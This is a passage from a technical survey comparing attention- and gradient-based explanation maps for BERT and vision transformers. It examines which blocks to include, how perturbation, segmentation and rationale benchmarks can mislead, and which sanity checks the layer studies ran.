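| Selected heads | all | .438 | .392 | .434 | .148 | .451 |

Without gradients, the final block beats rollout on four of the five datasets. With gradients, GAE beats the final block on every dataset except QQP, where the methods hardly differ. This fits the account above, because rollout multiplies attention to separators along with all other attention, while the gradient in GAE can reduce attention to separators before the multiplication.

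The second comparison does not isolate the effect of depth, though. The final-block map with gradients does worse than raw attention from the same block on four datasets, and on Yelp the scores are .376 against .104. In the Grad-SAM ablation, which averaged all the blocks, multiplying attention by its gradient improved results on every dataset, even without clipping. The large gap between the final-block map and GAE may therefore come partly from how Song and colleagues built that baseline, for example how they treated signs, and not only from the missing blocks.

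Their own method calculates relevance from only two kinds of attention head, positional and syntactic. Positional heads usually attend most to a fixed relative position, such as the next word. Syntactic heads often attend most to a word in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb's subject. But a random selection of the same number of heads did almost as well. On Yelp, the random heads improved on GAE by .022 and the selected heads by .030. Across the five datasets, the selected heads beat the random ones by only .003 to .008, and the random scores had standard deviations of .001 to .005.

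The filter also gives some indirect evidence about depth. Song and colleagues found positional heads mainly in the early blocks and syntactic heads mainly in the later ones. On SST-2, AOPC was .437 with only the positional heads, .438 with only the syntactic heads and .438 with both. On QQP, the three scores were .449, .450 and .451. Heads from mostly early blocks ranked the words about as well as heads from mostly late blocks. This may be because the gradient, even in an early block, includes the effect of later blocks. But if random heads do nearly as well, the test may be insensitive to which heads the filter keeps.

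### AttCAT and the effect of adding blocks

The most direct test of layers on text builds on AttCAT (2022), a method that combines token vectors, their gradients and attention weights. According to the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), AttCAT uses the direction of the gradient to distinguish words that support the output from words that count against it.

Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, added a reference text to this method. If $z_i^{(b)}$ is the vector of token *i* after block *b*, and $a_i^{(b)}$ is the average attention for that token, the score for class *c* is

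$$r_i=\sum_{b=1}^{L}a_i^{(b)}\left[\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial z_i^{(b)}}\cdot\left(z_i^{(b)}-u_i^{(b)}\right)\right]$$

Here $u_i^{(b)}$ is the vector at the same position in a text whose class score is close to zero. The subtraction should remove anything the two texts share that is unrelated to the class. Without the subtraction, the formula is essentially AttCAT.

Han and colleagues started with the second-to-last layer of BERT-base and added layers until they used all 12. They averaged the results over Amazon and Yelp reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, with 2,000 texts from each dataset except the smaller SST-2. Using all the layers gave an AOPC 1.52 times that of the second-to-last layer alone. Most of the gain came with the first three layers, and further layers added a little more. The average AOPC with all layers is about 0.70, which implies about 0.46 for the single layer. Transformer attribution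 with all 12 blocks also averages 0.46 in their tests.

One reason to start at the second-to-last layer is that its output, the input to the final block, is the last place where a word's vector can still affect the logit. The experiment therefore compares explanations taken at that point with explanations that draw on the whole network. In this test, using the last few blocks is clearly better than using one, but adding the earliest blocks helps little.

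Han and colleagues also report a 3.05-fold improvement in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the class probability after removal to the probability before it. This factor is hard to interpret because the formula gives negative numbers when the probability falls, but the printed scores are all positive. The scores must therefore be on some other scale.

Comparing Contrast-CAT to other methods has a further problem. It computes maps with up to 30 reference texts and keeps only the maps that do well in a deletion test, which removes the top words one by one and measures the fall in probability. The main evaluation is another deletion test, so the method has already selected its maps by nearly the same criterion. This affects its lead over other methods more than it affects the comparison of layers.

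The results for plain attention times gradient in the same paper look reversed:

| Removal order | Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first (higher is better) | Attention × gradient | .054 | .045 | .109 | .075 |
| | Contrast-CAT | .703 | .687 | .654 | .738 |
| Lowest scores first (lower is better) | Attention × gradient | .707 | .660 | .681 | .709 |
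| | Contrast-CAT | .058 | .048 | .147 | .047 |

Removing the words that attention times gradient ranks lowest does about as much damage as removing those that Contrast-CAT ranks highest. With its ranking reversed, attention times gradient would average .689 on the first test, against .696 for Contrast-CAT, and would do slightly better than Contrast-CAT on the second. A swapped sign in the code, or a gradient for the opposite class, would produce this pattern. The reported figures therefore should not count as evidence against gradient-weighted attention. If anything, they suggest that a correct version would perform much better.

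Other comparisons between methods also vary from paper to paper. On IMDB, Han and colleagues report an AOPC of .644 for AttCAT and .458 for Transformer attribution, while Song and colleagues report .340 for AttCAT and .384 for the closely related GAE. The two papers average over removal steps differently, which can change the size of the scores but does not obviously explain why the order changes. Their results do agree for attention without gradients. In Han and colleagues' tests, the final block beats rollout on Amazon (.424 to .327), Yelp (.412 to .282) and SST-2 (.386 to .329), with a near tie on IMDB.

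### The [CLS] row against the whole matrix

An all-block map can use only the [CLS] row of each attention map or add up all the rows, as Grad-SAM does when it averages all twelve blocks. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke compared these two options on fine-tuned BERT models in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (2025). They present their [CLS] version as a Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it, but note that for a plain sum the rule returns the original entries up to a constant. Their map is therefore the clipped gradient-weighted attention from [CLS] to each word, averaged over all blocks and heads.

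The scores below measure comprehensiveness, which is based on the fall in class probability after masking the top 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Higher is better:

| Map | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .070 | .039 | .020 |
| [CLS] attention, all blocks | .134 | .133 | .087 |
| Grad-SAM (all rows) | .152 | .115 | .086 |
| Gradient-weighted [CLS] row, all blocks | .227 | .236 | .144 |
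| SHAP | .219 | .178 | .163 |

SHAP estimates each word's effect by running the model many times with different words hidden. The gradient-weighted [CLS] row matches or beats it on two datasets and needs only one forward and one backward pass. On a second measure, how well the top words alone preserve the prediction, SHAP does better on IMDb and AG News and about the same on SST-2.

The large gap between the [CLS] row and Grad-SAM is relevant to the choice of layers. In the final block, the other rows have zero gradients, so the two maps use the same information there. They differ only in the first 11 blocks, where Grad-SAM also includes the other tokens' attention rows. Adding those rows made the ranking much worse.

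Exchanges between words may still be important. A word's information may pass through several positions before it reaches [CLS], and a sum over all rows counts it at each step. The sum also credits the positions along the way, as with "dull" in the example above. In a review of 200 tokens, each early block has about 200 other rows for every [CLS] row, so their many small positive values can outweigh the more direct signal. The result is evidence against adding all the rows with equal weight, but not against using the early blocks, because the better map also includes their [CLS] rows.

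### What each block does is a separate question

There is a larger literature on where BERT and similar models represent different kinds of linguistic information. Eggen and colleagues cite work by Vig and Belinkov, who found that attention in a language model follows grammatical relations most closely in the middle layers. Early layers focused more on position, and deep layers on longer-distance relations. Song and colleagues' maps of BERT's heads show a similar shift from position to syntax.

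Suzuki and colleagues reach a related conclusion by another method. For each pair of tokens in a block, they use integrated gradients, starting from a chosen baseline, to measure how much one token's input vector contributes to the other's output vector through both attention and the feed-forward network. On BERT-base, their visualizations show local relations in early blocks and integration across the sentence in later ones. The details depend on the baseline chosen for the attention step, which strongly affects how well the parts of a block add up to the whole.

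None of these studies ranks blocks by how well they explain a decision. An early block may link a negation to the word it applies to and still have a poor [CLS] map. A late block's map may predict the effect of deleting words quite well because it combines information from earlier blocks. Suzuki and colleagues' calculation does not involve a class score, so it cannot show which relations between words led the classifier to label a review "positive".

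### How the text evidence compares, and decoder-only classifiers

The case for using the final block is much weaker for text than for images. On ImageNet, researchers have compared single blocks and ranges of blocks using the same method. On BERT, the best direct test starts near the output and adds layers to the map. It does not include an early block alone, and it uses token vectors instead of attention gradients. The other comparisons change both the method and the number of blocks. Most of the datasets also consist of reviews, where a few strong words often determine the classification. Results might differ on tasks that depend on combining distant parts of a text.

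All of these comparisons use BERT-base. Decoder-only models, such as GPT-2 and Llama, have no [CLS] token at the front. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a classifier usually uses the last token, the only one that can attend to the whole text. A gradient-weighted map then uses the last token's row instead of the [CLS] row.

[CLS] starts out the same for every text, but the last token may be an actual word, and part of its own content reaches the classification head through the residual connections. A map of attention products leaves that part out.

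Researchers have tested explanations of decoder-only models, but these tests provide little evidence about which block to use. Achtibat and colleagues evaluated AttnLRP, which propagates relevance back to the input, on Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x7b. Han and colleagues also used GPT-2 and Llama 2 classifiers, but their main comparison of layers is on BERT-base.

Song and colleagues ran the closest test, using a version of GPT-2 that finds the answer to a question in a passage. They measured how much the 20 highest-scoring tokens overlapped with the answer. On two versions of the SQuAD question-answering dataset, final-block attention scored 28.97 and 27.85, while rollout scored 5.86 and 5.54. This agrees with the BERT results for attention without gradients. But the model predicts the start and end of an answer instead of a class, and a token map can score well by marking the answer even if other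 tokens led the model to it. It is still not known whether gradient-weighted attention should use the final block or all blocks in a classifier that reads the last token.

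## What the tests can and cannot decide

Nobody knows the true relevance map of a real classifier, so every ranking of methods or layers relies on a substitute measure. Perturbation tests measure how the model's output changes when the input is damaged, segmentation tests measure the map's overlap with an object, and rationale tests measure its agreement with people. A method or choice of layers can score better on one test and worse on another.

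### How two maps can swap places

Suppose a dog covers four patches of a picture, and the classifier (invented for this example) recognizes dogs only by their heads. Its probability for "dog" is 0.9 with the head and 0.1 without it. Map A mainly marks the head. Map B covers the whole animal but gives the head the lowest of the four scores:

| | Head | Chest | Back | Legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
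| Map B | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

A deletion test removes patches in order from highest score to lowest and averages the probability after each removal. With map A, the test removes the head first, and the average is 0.1. With map B, it removes the head last, and the average is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.7. Lower is better, so map A does much better on this test. When both maps are cut at 0.5 to compute IoU, map A keeps one of the dog's four patches and gets 0.25, while map B keeps all four and gets 1.0.

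The deletion result assumes that removing a patch only takes away its content. Suppose the tester paints the patches black instead, and a black square on the dog's chest makes the classifier answer "crossword puzzle", with only 0.05 left for "dog". With Map B, the tester removes the chest first, and the score is now 0.05. With Map A, the tester removes it last, and the score is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05)/4, or about 0.09. Map B now wins the deletion test too, although the classifier still uses only the head in the intact picture.

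Both kinds of reversal occur in practice. In Su and Luo's tests, BiCAM achieved its best IoU with a window of eight blocks but its best faithfulness with a window of twelve. In the wafer-map study by Jia and colleagues, blurring pixels instead of blanking them changed the ranking of the models.

### Damaged inputs and the filling value

Image classifiers train on complete pictures, so a picture with half its pixels missing lies outside the training data. A fall in accuracy therefore combines the loss of evidence with the effect of unfamiliar input, and the latter depends on the value used to fill the missing pixels. Even "zero" is ambiguous, because it means the average colour rather than black when pixel values are centred. Text tests have a similar problem, although BERT's initial training does include mask tokens.

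In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) used breast MRI scans to measure the effect of filling in removed patches. Their model processes each slice with a ViT, combines the slices with a second Transformer, and classifies the scan as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They tested seven explanation methods on 116 scans with four ways of removing patches. Three replace the patch with a value that is darker than anything in the test scans, brighter than anything in them, or equal to the minimum of the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, prevents the other tokens from attending to the patch, so the model receives no artificial content.

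The table shows deletion AUC, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies features and gradients entry by entry.

| Ranking of patches | Black | White | Scan minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .355 | .409 | .476 | .512 |
| Grad-SAM | .352 | .373 | .377 | .412 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | .346 | .342 | .327 | .336 |
| Grad-CAM | .347 | .332 | .323 | .336 |
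| HiResCAM | .358 | .383 | .388 | .417 |

With black filling, the test hardly separates any method from a random order, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. The random order scores .355, close to the one third expected from guessing among three classes, which suggests that a few black patches already ruin the prediction. With attention masking, the best methods beat the random order by .176.

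The filling mostly affects whether the test can distinguish good maps from bad ones. This is a narrower claim than Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that rankings depend strongly on the filling, but it fits their table better. Gradient-weighted rollout and Grad-CAM take the first two places in all four columns, and their confidence intervals overlap in each. The ranking of GMAR, the method that weights heads by gradient size, is uncertain because the paper gives it two scores in what appears to be the same test, .412 in one table and .445 in another.

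Poolpol and colleagues also tested how much of a gradient method's lead comes from knowing the class. Without gradients, final-block attention scored .407 with attention masking and rollout over all blocks scored .413, so using more blocks made no clear difference. To remove the class information from the gradient methods, they averaged each method's maps over the three classes. Gradient-weighted rollout went from .336 to .409, losing its lead over plain attention, while Grad-SAM hardly changed, going from .412 to .403. But the averaged versions also use absolute gradients, which removes the difference between evidence for and against a class, so the experiment can't show which loss matters more.

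One way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to retrain the model on pictures without their highest-scoring pixels. Poolpol and colleagues cite work by Hooker and colleagues that did this and found that several methods performed close to a random ranking. But retraining produces a different model, which may learn to use evidence that the original ignored. A map could then do badly even if it marked exactly what the original used.

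### What object masks and human rationales measure

Segmentation scores favour maps that cover the whole object, even if the model used only part of it. Adding blocks can therefore raise IoU just by spreading relevance over the object. Chefer and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that it is unclear whether a map should contain every pixel of the object or only the few locations that decide the label, and they chose to improve on the accepted benchmarks without settling the question.

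Favouring the centre of the picture also raises a map's segmentation score. In the HiLRP tests by Nishankar and colleagues, the control map, the fixed central blob mentioned earlier, had the best average precision and IoU of all the maps. The segmentation tests by Chefer and colleagues also use ImageNet pictures but have no such control, so it is unclear how much of a high score there comes from favouring the centre.

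Random guessing also scores well in the pointing game, for a similar reason. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar and colleagues found that the object's bounding box covers 59% of the picture on average, and a random point scored 0.61. They also measured the share of each map's total score that falls inside the object's exact outline, which is 18% for a random map. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on Swin in the pointing game, but only 51% of its map's total score was inside the outline. On ViT-B/16, it scored 0.93 in the pointing game and had 56% inside the outline.

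A map can score well on localization even when the calculation behind it has failed. In the HiLRP study, a version of AttnLRP without suitable rules for the hierarchical model EfficientViT-B2 produced relevance scores that summed to zero instead of the logit. It still scored 0.93 in the pointing game, because that test depends only on the position of the highest score.

Scoring maps against human rationales favours plausible maps over faithful ones. Suppose a review classifier has learned that a certain director's films get good reviews and relies on the name. A map that marks the name explains the classifier correctly, but an annotator would mark "moving and funny" instead. A map that marks those words would score higher on token-F1 but hide the classifier's fault, and explanations are often meant to expose such faults. The film-review test showed that the annotators' habit of marking whole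 sentences also biases the scores.

The MRI study shows this problem in a medical setting. In its example of a malignant scan, every class-specific map highlighted the lesion, so a doctor might find them all convincing. But their deletion scores over the whole test set ranged from .336 to about .445.

### The HiLRP benchmark

The HiLRP study compares 15 methods on 10 architectures, including two convolutional networks, two plain ViTs and six hierarchical or hybrid models. Its attention-gradient baseline is closest to the methods described here. These are the pointing-game scores on the two plain ViTs:

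| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | .93 | .90 |
| LIME | .87 | .89 |
| AttnLRP | .78 | .84 |
| Attention-gradient | .74 | .86 |
| HiLRP | .70 | .90 |
| Rollout | .64 | .48 |

Gradients clearly help on DeiT, where the difference from rollout is 38 pictures out of 100. The evidence is weaker on ViT-B, where the difference is only 10 pictures. Neither gradient-weighted maps nor rollout is defined on the other eight architectures.

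The people who ran the benchmark also developed HiLRP. They report that it trails the attention-gradient baseline on ViT-B and comes last on MobileViT-v2, but their choice of criteria helps it. After rejecting Faithfulness Correlation, the usual faithfulness measure, they rely mainly on conservation and on agreement with Shapley values. HiLRP's rules are designed to achieve conservation, whereas attention-gradient maps are not. Even so, HiLRP's relevance at the pixels added up to only 13% to 77% of the logit on the five models in their conservation table.

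Shapley values, which average each region's effect over many combinations of visible regions, are a more independent standard. On Swin, HiLRP's rank correlation with them was 0.528 and Grad-CAM's was 0.515, a difference within the noise. HiLRP was clearly ahead only on EfficientViT-B2, by 0.417 to 0.077. The Shapley comparison uses 50 images and three hierarchical models, none of which has attention-gradient maps, so it provides no evidence on whether HiLRP explains a plain ViT better than those maps do.

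### The August 2026 benchmark of ViTs and convolutional networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?*, which shares several authors with the HiLRP paper, tests 13 methods on eight models with 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Gradient-weighted attention is not one of the 13 methods.

The two benchmarks aren't independent. For 11 of the 13 methods they share, the pointing-game scores match to two decimal places on every shared model, and the range of Faithfulness Correlation scores is also identical. The results therefore look like one set of measurements. The number of images behind them is uncertain, because one paper reports a sample of 100 images for its full comparison and the other reports 1,000.

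The August study adds a stability score, Max-Sensitivity, which compares a picture's map with the maps of three slightly altered copies and records the largest change, so lower is better. It also uses the Faithfulness Estimate, which hides 448 pixels at a time and measures how well the map's scores track the change in output, so higher is better.

| Method | Max-Sensitivity: ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | Faithfulness Estimate: ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
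|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 | .229 | .013 | .052 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 | 0.21 | .178 | .015 | .051 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 | .170 | .089 | .027 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.93 | – | – | −.025 | – |
| Rollout | – | 0.09 | – | – | −.120 | – |

Rollout is the most stable of the 13 methods on ViT-B/16, but it has the lowest Faithfulness Estimate. Its maps are nearly flat, so they can change very little, and even a blank map would be perfectly stable.

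Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each location by a ratio of higher derivatives, is stable on the convolutional ResNet-50 and on Swin but not on the plain ViT. A few pictures cause most of the instability. When the researchers repeated the test on 100 pictures, the median score was 2.0, the mean 18.1 and the worst 523. Plain Grad-CAM scored 1.94 in the original test but 0.27 in the repeat, and the researchers say its score depends on the code and the layer used. Two papers could therefore report very different stability for "Grad-CAM" on the same ViT.

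Rankings of the methods also differed considerably between models. In the pointing game, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A result from one ViT is therefore weak evidence about another architecture.

The benchmark takes absolute values before scoring the maps, so for any method with signed scores, strong evidence against the class counts as strong evidence for it. This could partly explain why some gradient methods score low.

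### Why Faithfulness Correlation found no differences

Faithfulness Correlation hides random sets of pixels and correlates the total score of each set with the resulting change in the model's output. In both papers, the average for every method and model was between −0.072 and +0.085. The August study found no consistent ranking of the methods across its eight models (p = 0.57 in a Friedman test, which compares rankings).

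The HiLRP paper attributes this to the models' robustness, since hiding an important region hardly changes the logit and leaves little to correlate. The settings of the August test suggest a simpler cause, sampling noise. The test hides only 20 sets of pixels per picture, and each set contains 224 of the picture's 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent. If scores and output changes were unrelated, a correlation from 20 pairs would have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19}$, or 0.23. The median spread between pictures in the study was 0.234, almost exactly what sampling noise would produce.

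The result shows that this version of the test can't rank the methods, but not that the methods are equally faithful or that larger sets and more repetitions would find no difference. The August study limits its conclusion to the tested settings, whereas the HiLRP paper claims more broadly that the measure is uninformative on modern ViTs.

### Checks that need no ground truth

We can detect some faults without knowing the correct map. The simplest check is to change the class being explained. In a picture of a dog and a cat, the maps for "dog" and "cat" should differ, and removing the top patches in the "dog" map should lower the "dog" logit more than removing the top patches in the "cat" map. The second condition matters because the maps could differ and both be wrong. If the picture contains only a dog, similar maps for two breeds may be correct.

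Adebayo and colleagues introduced another check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, either in a cascade through the layers or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. A map that stays the same can't be explaining what the model learned. They also trained models on random labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods they tested fully passed.

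*Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) applies cascading randomization to maps from the final block of a small DeiT. The maps broke down as the randomization moved through the blocks, so they depend on learned weights. Passing this test is only weak evidence for a choice of layers. Raw attention would probably pass too, since it depends on learned queries and keys, yet it gives every class the same map.

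The outcome can also depend on how one compares the maps. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) cites a case in which integrated gradients failed with absolute scores but passed with signed ones. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten layers and measures change as one minus the absolute correlation, so a map whose signs all flipped would count as unchanged.

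Cosine similarity causes a different problem for gradient-weighted rollout, because it can stay high even when the ranking of patches changes. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) tested the method on a small ViT without a [CLS] token. After randomization, the cosine similarity between old and new maps stayed close to 1, although the maps agreed less on the ranking of patches and shared fewer top patches. This is probably because the identity matrix in the product gives each patch a score of about 1 before attention adds anything. For example, the maps (1.00, 1.02, 1.01) and (1.02, 1.00, 1.01) rank three patches in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.9999. Rank correlation is a better measure for maps meant to rank patches.

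Comparing a map with a random one shows how much of a deletion or insertion score comes from the map itself. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tests Transformer attribution on 2,000 pictures and subtracts each picture's score for a random map. The insertion score exceeded the random score by 0.20 for the original model and by 0.32 after fine-tuning. After the study removed 70% of the model's weights and used distillation to restore its performance, this difference grew by 0.05, but the insertion score divided by the model's confidence in the intact picture fell. The conclusion can therefore depend on how the score is corrected for confidence.

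### Which checks the layer studies ran

The remaining check is to repeat a perturbation test with another filling. The table lists the checks reported in the main text of four studies that compare the final block with a larger set of blocks:

| Study | Blocks compared | Change of class | Random weights | Random maps | Second filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | Final, second from input, all | Full method only | No | No | No |
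| Su and Luo | Last 1, 4, 8 and 12 | Full method only | No | No | No |
| Jia and colleagues | Final and all, without gradients | No | No | No | Rollout only |
| Poolpol and colleagues | Final and all, without gradients | Gradient methods only | No | Yes | Gradient methods only |

Several studies ran a check on some of their maps but not on their comparison of blocks. Chefer and colleagues ran perturbation tests on their full method for both the predicted and the correct class, but tested the single-block versions only for the predicted class. No study in the table repeated a comparison of blocks with a second filling.

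These gaps matter most for close results. In the ablation by Chefer and colleagues, the final block and all blocks differed by only 0.98 on positive AUC, and a different filling could plausibly reverse their order. The early block was more than nine points worse than the final one, so reversing that order would take a much larger change in the scores.
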